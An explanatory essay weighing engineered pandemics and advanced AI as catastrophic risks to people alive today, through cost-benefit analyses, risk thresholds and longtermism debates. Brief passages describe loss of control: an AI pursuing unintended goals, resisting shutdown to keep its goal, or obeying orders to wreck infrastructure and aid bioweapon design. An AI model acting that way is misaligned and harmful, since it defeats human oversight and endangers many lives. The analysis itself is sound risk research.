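# Engineered pandemics and advanced AI as catastrophic risks to people alive today, and the case that they are neglected

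## What is claimed about the two risks

An engineered pandemic is one caused by a virus or bacterium that people have made or modified, whether they release it on purpose or by accident. Advanced AI has no agreed definition, but in this debate the term usually means systems that could plan, act and outperform people across most kinds of intellectual work. Writers on large-scale disasters often name the two together as the technological threats most likely to kill a large share of people alive today.

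The claim is that an engineered pathogen or an advanced AI system could kill a large share of humanity within the lifetimes of people alive today, and that governments and donors do far less to prevent this than the stakes warrant. Someone can hold this view and still expect that neither disaster will happen. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, note that their argument often requires only that the probabilities exceed some low value. Many people accept only one part of the claim, either the danger or the neglect.

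### The routes to disaster

A pathogen can get out because somebody wants it to. In 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to newsrooms and two US senators, infecting 22 people and killing five, and the fear is of the same act with a germ that passes from person to person. It can also get out by accident. In 1977 a flu strain that seemed frozen in time since 1950 began infecting people, mostly the young, a pattern that fits a vaccine trial gone wrong. (As far as anyone knows, nobody had engineered that strain. It shows that a germ from a laboratory can reach the world, which is only half of the worry.)

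Both cases come from *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours. In the charity's view, accidents seem more likely than deliberate release because most biologists mean well, but an attacker could choose the germ and the place of release to do the most damage. 80,000 Hours suspects that deliberate release is the greater danger overall, but says this is a guess.

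AI risks have the same division between misuse, where people do harm on purpose, and accident, where nobody intends the harm. In a case of misuse, a government or criminal group might order a capable AI system to disable the power and water networks of a dozen countries, and the system would do it. The accident that gets the most attention is loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system that pursues aims they did not intend. Shulman and Thornley give a harmless example of how a system can come to have such aims. A program that had learned to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end kept running right after experimenters moved the coin. The worry is that the same mismatch could occur in a system able to work out that it will miss its goal if someone switches it off.

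Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that none of this requires a machine that hates anybody. They also treat careless organisations and races between competitors as separate sources of disaster. Nobody intends the result in those cases, so they count as accidents.

The biological and AI risks overlap where an AI system helps someone make a pathogen. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, tried to cause mass casualties with biological agents but lacked the technology and expertise. A later cult might get the missing expertise from a chatbot. A forecaster who gives separate probabilities for an engineered pandemic and an AI catastrophe may have counted this scenario in both, or in neither. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) had to deal with a version of this problem. It estimates the chance that a pandemic would delay AI, so it had to exclude any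 pandemic that AI itself might start.

### How many deaths make a catastrophe

People who estimate these risks use different thresholds for what counts as a catastrophe, and *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, acknowledges that "global catastrophic risk" has no single precise definition. Four thresholds are common.

The lowest threshold is the death of 1 percent of humanity, or about 80 million people today. The 1918 influenza exceeded 1 percent, killing 50 to 100 million people in a world of fewer than two billion. COVID-19 did not, even though its true toll may be far higher than the roughly seven million recorded deaths.

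The next threshold is the death of 10 percent of the world's population, roughly the share that the Black Death killed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses this threshold to define "catastrophic", but it gives as an example the 1918 influenza, which killed at most 5 percent and so doesn't meet the definition.

Shulman and Thornley set a much higher threshold of 5 billion deaths, around 60 percent of everyone alive, and no past catastrophe has come close to it.

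The last term, extinction, is defined in more than one way. Sienicki and Sienicki use it to mean that the last human being is gone. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise held in 2022, counted any human population below 5,000 as extinct in its question on AI. Many of the best-known estimates are of existential catastrophe, a wider category that includes both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Some writers, including Sienicki and Sienicki, also count permanent disempowerment, in which people lose all say over the future but might still live in comfort. On that definition, a probability of existential catastrophe from AI is not a probability of mass death, which matters when the concern is whether people alive today will be killed.

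In a 2008 survey of people attending a conference on global catastrophes, the median estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics varied fifteenfold depending on the severity of the outcome. Respondents gave a median probability of 30 percent that an engineered pandemic would kill at least a million people before 2100, 10 percent that one would kill at least a billion, and 2 percent that one would cause human extinction.

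No fixed ratio converts an estimate of the risk of catastrophe into an estimate of the risk of extinction. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the median expert in the 2022 tournament put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent and of extinction at 6 percent, a ratio of roughly three to one. The median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate short-range predictions) gave 9 percent and 1 percent, a ratio of nine to one.

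Published papers still make mistakes when comparing risk estimates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* lists two estimates of 3 percent for engineered pandemics. One is the chance, by 2050, of a pandemic that kills at least 1 percent of humanity. The other, from the philosopher Toby Ord, is the chance of an existential catastrophe over a century. The paper finds "decent agreement" among its forecasters, but these two estimates express very different beliefs. Anyone who accepts Ord's figure must think that a pandemic killing at least 1 percent of humanity is much more likely than 3 percent. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) makes a smaller mistake by presenting Ord's estimates of existential catastrophe as probabilities of extinction.

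### What "neglected" means

The second half of the claim uses "neglected" in a semi-technical sense. It comes from the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, which the grant-maker Coefficient Giving devised and to which 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative form. The aim is to estimate how much good an extra dollar would do. Nobody can observe that directly, so the framework splits it into three ratios:

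good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ percent of the problem solved) × (percent of the problem solved ÷ percent increase in resources) × (percent increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The first ratio, importance, is how much better the world would be if the problem were solved. The second, tractability, is how much of the problem a given proportional increase in effort would solve. The third, neglectedness, is larger when fewer resources go to the problem, because each extra dollar is then a bigger share of the total. The product of the three is good done per dollar, because the inner terms cancel.

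Suppose two problems are equally important and equally tractable, but the world spends 50 million dollars a year on one and 5 billion on the other. An extra 10 million dollars raises the smaller budget by 20 percent and the larger by 0.2 percent, so the money does 100 times as much good in the smaller field.

That answer assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that every doubling of resources solves the same additional share of the problem. It is also slightly rounded. If a doubling solves a tenth of either problem, the 10 million dollars solves 2.6 percent of the small field's problem and 0.029 percent of the large one's, a ratio of about 91. The ratio is exactly 100 for the first extra dollar, but it is lower for the full sum because 10 million dollars is enough to use up some of the small field's easiest gains.

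Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that returns should be logarithmic because a field usually consists of many unlike problems, and people solve the easiest and most rewarding ones first. He points to American drug approvals, which have risen in roughly a straight line while research spending grew exponentially, as a logarithmic curve would imply. He calls this a law only in the sense that Moore's law is one, and expects it to fail at the very beginning and end of a field. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* turns it into a rule of thumb that progress is about ten times harder when a field already has ten times the resources.

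A small budget therefore suggests that extra money would achieve a lot, but this can mislead. *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight, and 80,000 Hours itself accepts that neglect is a good sign only where others have stayed away for bad reasons. Few institutes study how to prevent ageing, for instance, partly because many scientists think it can't be done. How neglected a problem looks also depends on how it is defined. Pandemic prevention looks much more neglected if one counts only work on pathogens that could kill billions than if one counts all spending against infectious disease.

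### Where the pairing came from, and why some dropped the appeal to the future

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees gave present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving the century. He feared engineered viruses and superintelligent machines, among other things. A year later, the American judge Richard Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to such disasters in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, against about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. In 2023, more than 350 AI experts and public figures signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war".

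Ord himself is motivated mostly by the future. In *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves*, he says he is inspired by the "wonderful and vast future" that a catastrophe would destroy. This is close to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority.

Others who share his alarm argue on different grounds. In an interview published as *Carl Shulman on the common-sense case for existential risk work* (Wiblin and Harris 2021), Shulman argued that preventing such disasters should be a high priority even for people who place no special value on the distant future. He and Thornley later gave two reasons for not relying on the longtermist argument. First, many people don't believe that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Second, a government that took the argument seriously would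 have to demand extreme sacrifices from living people for minuscule reductions in risk, which voters would refuse. Shulman and Thornley instead use ordinary cost-benefit analysis that counts only the present generation.

In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander complained that advocates open with the moral worth of people in the year 30,000, when the danger they have in mind might kill "you and everyone you know". He thought that longtermism and concern for people alive today rarely recommend different things in practice, but he gave an example where they would. The choice is between lifting a billion people out of poverty for certain and removing a 1 percent chance of a war that kills all 10 billion. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, someone who counts only present people is indifferent, while a longtermist much prefers to remove the risk of war.

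Alexander doubted that such choices come up. He calculated that cutting the chance of apocalypse by one in a million is worth 7,000 present lives, which the best global health charities could save for about $30 million. He expected $30 million spent on prevention to cut the chance by much more than that. He may be right, but he offers no evidence, and if he is wrong, a person who cares only about the living should give to the health charities.

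Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who doesn't consider himself a longtermist, argued that same year that work on both risks is justified if AI has at least a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction within his lifetime, and biology at least 0.1 percent. Critics replied that a problem's size doesn't justify working on it without a plan that would reduce it, and that people who work on factory farming can also call their cause huge and neglected.

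William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped popularise longtermism, replied in a comment on Alexander's post. He agreed that a sane world would do far more about these risks even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he thought the overlap between longtermism and this short-term view was fragile. If AI progress slowed, he argued, people who had joined out of fear for their own lives would leave. Others might decide that the benefits of AI to them so outweighed the risks that it should be developed faster.

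That last reaction has become one of the main positions against the claim. The claim's defenders argue that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify much more spending on prevention, even without counting future generations. This can be called the present-generation case. Some opponents think the danger is exaggerated. Others accept that it is real but say that people alive today have better uses for the money, or have more to gain from advanced AI than to fear from it. Still others agree that the world once neglected both risks but think it no longer does.

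## The case from the interests of people alive today

Governments already pay to reduce small risks of death. Before a US agency requires safer roads or cleaner power plants, its economists estimate how many deaths the rule would prevent, multiply that by the value of a statistical life, and compare the result with the cost. They estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay for a little more safety, or by looking at how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

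The present-generation case applies the same method to disasters that could kill billions. It requires no unusual moral premise, because a government that will pay $7 million to prevent an expected death on the road has no obvious reason to pay less to prevent one from an engineered virus. But it holds only if some affordable set of measures would reduce the risk enough to justify the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the fullest version of the argument. When they wrote it, Shulman was an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and Thornley was a researcher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

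### One American's risk over ten years

Shulman and Thornley start from Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. They treat the three as independent, so the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83 percent, which leaves a 17 percent chance of at least one. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is about 1.85 percent per decade.

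Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, out of a world population of fewer than 9 billion. If one happens and everyone is equally exposed, each person has at least a 5/9 chance of dying. Multiplying 5/9 by the 1.85 percent chance of such a catastrophe gives 1.03 percent. They lower this to about 1 percent because some Americans (6.45 percent over the decade) will die of other causes first. They call the 1 percent risk roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The road deaths they cite, about 41,000 a year, make it closer to eight times, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.

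Some of these steps probably make the figure too low and others too high. Ord's figures for AI and pandemics measure the risk of existential catastrophe rather than of 5 billion deaths, which probably makes the pandemic figure too low for this purpose and may make the AI figure too high. Shulman and Thornley don't adjust for either problem. They also assume that a full-scale nuclear war would kill at least 5 billion people, though Shulman expects a less deadly famine than the estimate they cite. They concede that the worst of the danger from AI and pathogens may be more than ten years away, in which case spreading the risk evenly over time overstates it for this decade.

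Shulman and Thornley give no figure that excludes nuclear war, which isn't part of the claim about the two technologies. The arithmetic in this paragraph is not theirs, but it uses their method. The chance of escaping both AI and engineered pandemics for a century is 0.90 × 0.97, or 87.3 percent. That leaves a 12.7 percent risk, or about 1.35 percent per decade, and 5/9 of this is about 0.75 percent. So on Ord's numbers, an American has roughly a 1 in 130 chance of dying in one of these two disasters in the next ten years. AI accounts for more than three quarters of that risk.

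### The cost-benefit test

Spending on a large risk is justified only if it would reduce the risk. Shulman and Thornley therefore propose a package of measures for the US government to fund for a decade. The measures against pandemics include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the virus families most likely to cause a pandemic, safer laboratories, and a Nucleic Acid Observatory, a network to monitor waterways and sewage for signs of a spreading germ. The measures against nuclear war include arms control and taking missiles off hair-trigger alert. Those for AI include research on making powerful systems do what their developers intend, and work on rules and institutions to govern them.

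They project that all this would cost less than $400 billion, and they expect it to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points (5/9 of 0.1, rounded down).
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
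3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Benefits that arrive later count for less. If the government pays the whole cost at the start and the benefit comes only after ten years, a discount rate of 7 percent a year shrinks $1.27 trillion to $646 billion.

That is still well above $400 billion. But it includes benefits to Americans born during the decade, which don't count in a case based on people alive today. Shulman and Thornley use population projections and life expectancies to calculate that about 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Their share is worth about $517 billion, so the package passes a cost-benefit test even if only their benefits are counted.

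Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. Seven percent is the highest discount rate that US regulators use, and $7 million is their lowest value for a life. The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the United States. Cutting the chance of losing 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives in expectation, and less than 4 percent of those are American.

Shulman and Thornley then use inputs they find more reasonable: a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3 percent discount rate. The benefit becomes about $8 trillion, more than 20 times the cost. Most of the increase comes from the larger cut in risk. If the cut stayed at 0.1 percentage points and only the value per life and the discount rate changed, the benefit would be about 4 times the cost.

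Health economists often put a lower value on life, which makes the case for the package much weaker. American analysts commonly judge a medical treatment worth funding if it costs no more than $50,000 per year of healthy life gained. Shulman and Thornley object that this threshold dates from the 1990s and that inflation and growth alone would take it above $100,000. At $100,000, the 0.1-point cut is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At $50,000, it would be worth half that, and the package as a whole would not be worth its cost, though Shulman and Thornley believe many of the individual measures still would be.

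### How much risk the money has to remove

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit calculation depends on how much their package would reduce the risk, not on the 17 percent figure, and they don't derive the size of that reduction. They ask the reader to imagine an enormous set of worlds like this one in 2025, in which each uncertain possibility appears in proportion to the evidence for it. They claim that the package would prevent a global catastrophe within the decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of those worlds, and call this "a low bar". This restates a 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk in a way that may make the number easier to accept, but it gives no reason to think the number is right. They say that a full defence would take more detail than they have room for.

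The $400 billion package would break even if it cut the risk by about 0.06 percentage points, since a cut of 0.1 points is worth $646 billion. If we count only Americans alive today, the break-even cut is about 0.08 points. This calculation and the table below are not Shulman and Thornley's, but all the inputs are. If the total risk is 1.85 percent, a 0.06-point cut removes one thirtieth of it, which seems a modest requirement for $400 billion. If the true risk is a tenth as large, as some forecasters think, the package would have to remove a third of it.

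The break-even point for the whole package also obscures how unevenly the costs are divided. In a footnote, Shulman and Thornley itemise costs that total $319.6 billion before rounding up, of which about $300 billion is for pandemics. AI safety and governance get "up to $10 billion", and so do the nuclear measures.

| Danger | Risk per decade, from Ord's estimates | Cost of the measures | Cut needed to break even | Share of that danger the measures must remove |
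|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.05% | $10 billion | 0.0015 points | about 1 part in 700 |
| Engineered pandemics | 0.30% | $300 billion | 0.046 points | about 1 part in 7 |
| Nuclear war | 0.51% | $10 billion | 0.0015 points | about 1 part in 330 |

So if Ord is roughly right about the risk from AI, even a tiny reduction in it would justify the cost of the AI measures. To justify their cost, the pandemic measures would have to reduce the risk from engineered pathogens by about 15 percent, or somewhat less if pandemics that kill billions are more likely than Ord's 3 percent. That is a substantial reduction, though it may be achievable.

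The split also makes the 0.5-point cut, and therefore the ratio of 20, harder to believe. Half a point is more than a quarter of the total risk. On Ord's estimates, eliminating engineered pandemics would cut the risk by only 0.3 points, so the remaining 0.2 would have to come from $20 billion spent on reducing the risks from AI and nuclear war.

Shulman and Thornley's second argument for the pandemic measures is much more robust because it doesn't rely on forecasts of anything unprecedented. COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate. Lowering the chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points a year would therefore be worth 0.2 percent of $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year, and the measures cost about $30 billion a year. Pandemics as bad as COVID-19 come about once a century, a risk of 1 percent a year, so the measures would have to prevent one in five of them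 to achieve that reduction.

The margin is small, but the $16 trillion figure is probably too low, since it is based on a projection of 625,000 American deaths and the confirmed toll later passed 1.2 million. The argument applies equally to natural pandemics, so it can justify the spending even to someone who thinks engineered pathogens will never kill billions. For the same reason, it doesn't support the claim that they might.

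### The last billion, and smaller countries

Ord himself raised two problems with the test in the discussion under Shulman and Thornley's post on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023. First, he said, cost-benefit analysis should assess what each additional sum buys, but they had tested the package only as a whole. If the package's benefits barely exceed its costs overall, and some parts are better value than others, the worst parts must cost more than they are worth. A government that followed the method strictly would fund only the parts worth their cost, perhaps spending well under $400 billion. Second, he said officials usually disapprove of large spending decisions that depend on a guess about how much a measure will reduce a risk.

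Ord's second difficulty was that the cost-benefit case holds only for a large, rich country. Britain has a fifth of America's population, and he thought its government valued a life at about a fifth of the American figure, so the same package would be worth about a twenty-fifth as much there.

Thornley replied that the main calculation was very conservative and that each measure might plausibly pass with more reasonable inputs. The exchange led him to write a new paragraph with less cautious estimates. The new estimates answer the first difficulty if the 0.5-point cut is right, but they don't quite answer the second, because dividing even a ratio of 20 by 25 gives 0.8, which is below 1.

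For smaller countries, the argument therefore depends on cost-sharing. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, this measure is too expensive for the United States alone, but a coalition could share the cost and every member would gain. Ord objected that such agreements are notoriously hard to reach even when they benefit everyone. Thornley agreed, but took some hope from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer. Cost-benefit analysis suggested that the United States would gain from following the treaty alone, and would gain more if others joined.

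### How much to spend on AI alone

Another economic argument compares AI with COVID-19. In response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent, Americans cut back on normal life so sharply that the economy lost nearly 4 percent of GDP. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) points out that many experts think AI is at least that dangerous over the next decade, so a comparable expense might be worthwhile. He doesn't put much weight on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4 percent was the right amount.

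His main argument uses the value of a statistical life, which he puts at $10 million. Someone who values their life at that rate should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 percent risk of death. That is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000), but it protects all the years the person has left. Spread over one or two decades, it comes to 5 to 10 percent of income a year. The full amount is justified only if it removes the entire risk, and spending that removes part of the risk is worth proportionally less.

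To find the right amount, Jones models a typical person who divides their income between consumption and prevention. After some years, AI either kills everyone or it doesn't, and the chance that it does is lower if people have spent more on prevention. (The model takes for granted that people will build advanced AI, so it has nothing to say on whether they should.) The best division satisfies this equation:

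share of income spent on prevention ÷ share consumed = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of consumption, and $10 million is about 180 years' worth for an average American. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, both of which Jones regards as low, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

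In the full model, the effectiveness of spending depends on what fraction of the risk money could ever remove, and how much of that fraction would be removed by spending an entire year's GDP. Jones sets both at one half in his baseline, so spending a year's GDP removes a quarter of the risk. With a starting risk of 1 percent and ten years to prepare, optimal spending in the model is 15.8 percent of GDP every year.

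Because the inputs are so uncertain, he also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP and was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. That second result is the basis for his main conclusion that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most cases, with no weight on future generations.

In 33.1 percent of runs, though, the best amount to spend was nothing. This happens when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. The baseline recommendation falls to zero if the spending is one fifth as effective, or if the risk is 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent. Jones chose the ranges for effectiveness rather than estimating them from evidence, and he doesn't specify what the money would buy. One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, whereas Shulman and Thornley, who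 were pricing particular kinds of work, thought AI safety and governance might use up to $1 billion a year.

The March 2025 version of the model also seems to have an accounting problem. (This check is not from Jones.) Spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the baseline, it lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 at Jones's value of $10 million per life. The recommended spending therefore costs about four times as much as it is worth. The model probably includes ten years of spending when calculating the reduction in risk, but only one year when calculating what each person gives up.

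With the full cost included, spending 1 percent of GDP a year for a decade comes to $8,500 per person and has to lower the risk by about 0.085 percentage points to break even. On Jones's baseline assumptions, it would lower the risk by about 0.034 points. The headline result therefore holds only if spending is about two and a half times as effective as he assumes, or if the starting risk is nearer 2.5 percent than 1 percent. Either is possible. This doesn't affect his point that people should be willing to pay a great deal to escape a 1 percent risk of death, but that point supports a particular budget less strongly than the paper suggests.

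### Several catastrophes at once

Jones looks at AI by itself. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that it would be a mistake to run the same analysis separately for engineered pandemics and nuclear war, then add up the recommended budgets. Even when the benefit of averting each catastrophe is greater than the cost, it doesn't follow that society should avert them all. The paper covers threats such as nuclear terrorism, a "mega-virus" and climate change, and gives a rule for choosing which to avert.

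Suppose, for example, that society faces ten possible catastrophes, and that averting any one of them would cost 12 percent of everybody's income but be worth 15 percent. Each is worth averting on its own. But a society that averts all ten, giving up 12 percent of its remaining income each time, ends with 28 percent of its original income. Losing another 12 percent hurts people far more when they are that much poorer, so long before the tenth catastrophe they would do better to keep the money and live with the remaining risks.

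This matters little for a package of $400 billion over ten years, which is about 0.14 percent of American GDP a year and wouldn't make anybody noticeably poorer. But it matters a lot for budgets like those in Jones's model, because a country can't treat 15.8 percent of GDP as the right amount to spend on AI risk and then add a similar sum for each of the other dangers.

Measures against the same danger can also reduce each other's benefit, at any scale. Shulman and Thornley suppose a 10 percent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 percent chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. The combined risk is 1 percent. Safer research would halve the first number and an observatory would halve the second, so either one alone would remove half a percentage point. Whichever is added second would remove only a quarter of a point,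 because the first would already have halved the combined risk. Shulman and Thornley avoid counting the same benefit twice by testing the whole package at once. But this also lets a weak measure pass because it is grouped with strong ones, which was Ord's complaint about averages.

### Whether to leave the future out

The case so far leaves out people who don't yet exist. Shulman and Thornley want governments to decide in roughly this way because following the longtermist argument would require sacrifices from people alive today. The best-known version of that argument is that the number of future people could be enormous, their lives will probably be good, and it is better if more good lives are lived. If so, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction would outweigh almost any sacrifice by the living.

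A government that acted on this argument would go beyond funding vaccines and safety research. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay out of any field that added even slightly to the risk, or build underground colonies whose residents lived permanently cut off from the world and trained to rebuild civilisation. To pay for these measures, it would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. Shulman and Thornley call this overshooting, because an argument meant to justify more spending ends up justifying spending nearly everything.

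Ord rejected this in the same forum discussion. He argued that believing people matter equally whenever they live doesn't require vast sacrifices, any more than believing they matter equally wherever they live does. An ethical theory can give weight to the future and still limit what people are required to do for it, or what a government may force on them. He also thought that many people who have never heard of longtermism would think it especially bad to be the generation that ended humanity, and that some feel they owe it to the thousands of generations before them to prevent this. He saw no reason to keep such concerns out of politics, where they may move voters and ministers more than cost-benefit analysis does. He also pointed out that people admire leaders who got ahead of public opinion, as in the ending of slavery.

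He also suspected a straw man, since he knew of no serious longtermist proposal that went to these extremes. In *The Precipice*, he suggested that the world might eventually spend 1 percent of its output on protecting its future. That is about seven times the share of GDP that the American package would take, but it would not be ruinous.

Shulman and Thornley conceded much of this, agreeing that other longtermist arguments don't overshoot and that advocates may appeal to future generations if it helps get worthwhile measures funded. Their remaining objection was practical. A government has to know how much a billion dollars must reduce the risk to be worth spending, and it can't work that out from a general sense that extinction would be especially terrible.

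Their own proposal for including moral concern is to count what living citizens would willingly pay to benefit people in the future. If each American would pay $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects that do little for people alive today, such as refuges where a few survivors could wait out a disaster. The US Department of Justice set a precedent when it weighed the cost of making buildings accessible and counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to benefit those who do.

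How much is lost by ignoring future generations depends on whether a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. Shulman and Thornley argue that it would, because the best measures pass a cost-benefit test anyway and further spending brings steeply diminishing returns. They illustrate this with a graph, but they say that the positions of the measures are provisional and the scale is not accurate, so the claim is a judgement and not a result. Ord guessed that the test would justify funding a notably smaller package than theirs, and a much smaller one outside the United States. If he is right, much of the prevention that Shulman and Thornley expect people to fund out of self-interest would have to be funded out of concern for future generations.

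## The view that the danger is exaggerated

Shulman and Thornley's case starts from risk estimates that many scientists think are far too high. Some critics say that a catastrophe is impossible, some that it is very unlikely, and some that nobody can estimate its probability. The same writer often switches between these claims, though they have very different consequences for the case based on risks to people alive today.

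If catastrophe is impossible, the case collapses. If it is only unlikely, the question is how unlikely. The AI measures in Shulman and Thornley's package cost about $10 billion and break even if they cut the risk by 0.0015 percentage points. So if the chance that AI kills 5 billion people this decade is below about 1 in 65,000, the measures aren't worth their cost even if they remove the danger completely. But a sceptic who puts the chance at 1 in 1,000, about a tenth of what Ord's estimates imply, should still pay for them if they would remove one part in 65 of the danger. The pandemic measures cost thirty times as much, so the threshold for them is about 1 in 2,000. (These thresholds use Shulman and Thornley's cautious inputs, but the calculation is not theirs. Counting smaller disasters would lower the thresholds.)

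### Why so few people have built biological weapons

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that tacit knowledge and organisation have been greater obstacles to making biological weapons than a lack of information. Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and can't get from written instructions. Organisation matters because a weapon needs specialists from several fields who learn from one another over years, and the secrecy of a weapons programme keeps them apart. Soviet scientists needed years to get an established anthrax process working at a new plant, even with the written protocols and experienced staff.

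In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera reports interviews with biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience. They told her that biological weapons are difficult to make and that AI may not change this much in the near term.

*Omniscience is Not Omnipotence* applies the argument directly to AI. It holds that the obstacles are materials, equipment, time and repeated failure, which more intelligence doesn't remove. Suppliers want to know who their customers are, and colleagues notice unexplained orders. The work also has many steps, several of which fail more than a tenth of the time. If each of 20 steps works 90 percent of the time, all 20 work on the first try only 12 percent of the time. An attacker can repeat a failed step, but each repeat costs money and gives someone another chance to notice. The essay calls the resulting risk "incredibly small",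 though not zero.

One good reply is that a small chance of success per attempt can still add up. If 1,000 people each had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63 percent. The risk therefore depends heavily on how many people would try, and that number seems to be low. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine a year, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, yet attacks are extremely rare. This is reassuring about motives but less so about AI, because if the few people who want to kill on this scale mostly lack the skill, a tool that supplied it would matter a lot.

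The second reply, which a reader posted under the essay, is that the argument assumes laboratories will keep working as they do today. If AI systems design experiments that robots or barely trained workers carry out with little supervision, far fewer people would need tacit knowledge, and fewer would be able to notice dangerous work. Laboratory trials are needed to determine whether AI can already replace hands-on skill.

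Even if the essay is right that AI is not to blame, the danger from engineered pathogens is no smaller. According to the essay, a state could already make and release a biological weapon, and a hostile AI would probably not use biology when there are "far easier and cheaper and faster ways to kill people". The second point gives little reassurance about AI, since those other ways would still be available to it.

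### Designs without laboratory data

The argument became much more public in August 2026, when the economics blogger Noah Smith imagined a heartbroken teenager asking an AI system with its safeguards removed to design lethal viruses and find a laboratory to make them. In *Here's how we're all going to die*, Smith (2026) gave AI-enabled bioterrorism about a 10 percent chance of bringing down civilisation, a figure he said was off the top of his head. He had been a sceptic in 2023, when he argued that language models could only talk and so couldn't yet threaten humanity. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he still thought this was probably right about the models of that time.

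Several biologists replied that a design is only a guess until somebody tests it. Their best evidence is an experiment that Smith had cited for the other side, in which Stanford researchers used an AI model to write the genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers built 285 of the designs, and 16 worked. Wain-Hobson, in *Academics, it's so simple. Do no harm*, asks whether this counts as a success for AI or as 269 failures. The model was trained on more than 14,000 genomes of one group of bacterial viruses, and he points out that far less data exists on how an animal virus comes to spread efficiently between people. The working designs were also more than 90 percent similar to known viruses, as Scientific American reported, and the model was not trained on viruses that infect plants or animals. The New York Times (2026) reported that nobody yet knows whether it would do as well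 with other groups of viruses.

Ramez Naam, a technologist and futurist, took the biologists' side in a public conversation with Smith, arguing that even AI could not create a civilisation-ending virus. Smith granted that models trained on little biological data soon stop improving, but he thought existing data might hold much more than people have extracted, and he noted that AI companies are buying robotic laboratories to produce more data. By Smith's account, these points did little to persuade Naam. The two began to agree only when Smith turned to defences such as early-warning systems and cleaner indoor air, which Naam could support without accepting a risk anywhere near 10 percent.

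The shortage of laboratory data may not last. Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist* reported that GPT-5, an OpenAI model, has run 36,000 experiments through a robotic laboratory. That work aimed to make a protein more cheaply, which is a long way from making a dangerous virus, but it shows that a model can generate its own data. The share of designs that work has also risen in one kind of protein design, from about one in a thousand in 2022 to half in 2025, according to Kaelber (2026) in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*.

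Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, faults both camps. He thinks AI already helps moderately skilled people modify existing viruses, but that it can't invent an entirely new one and that people would still need laboratory supplies. If he is right, the near-term danger would resemble the pandemics the world already faces.

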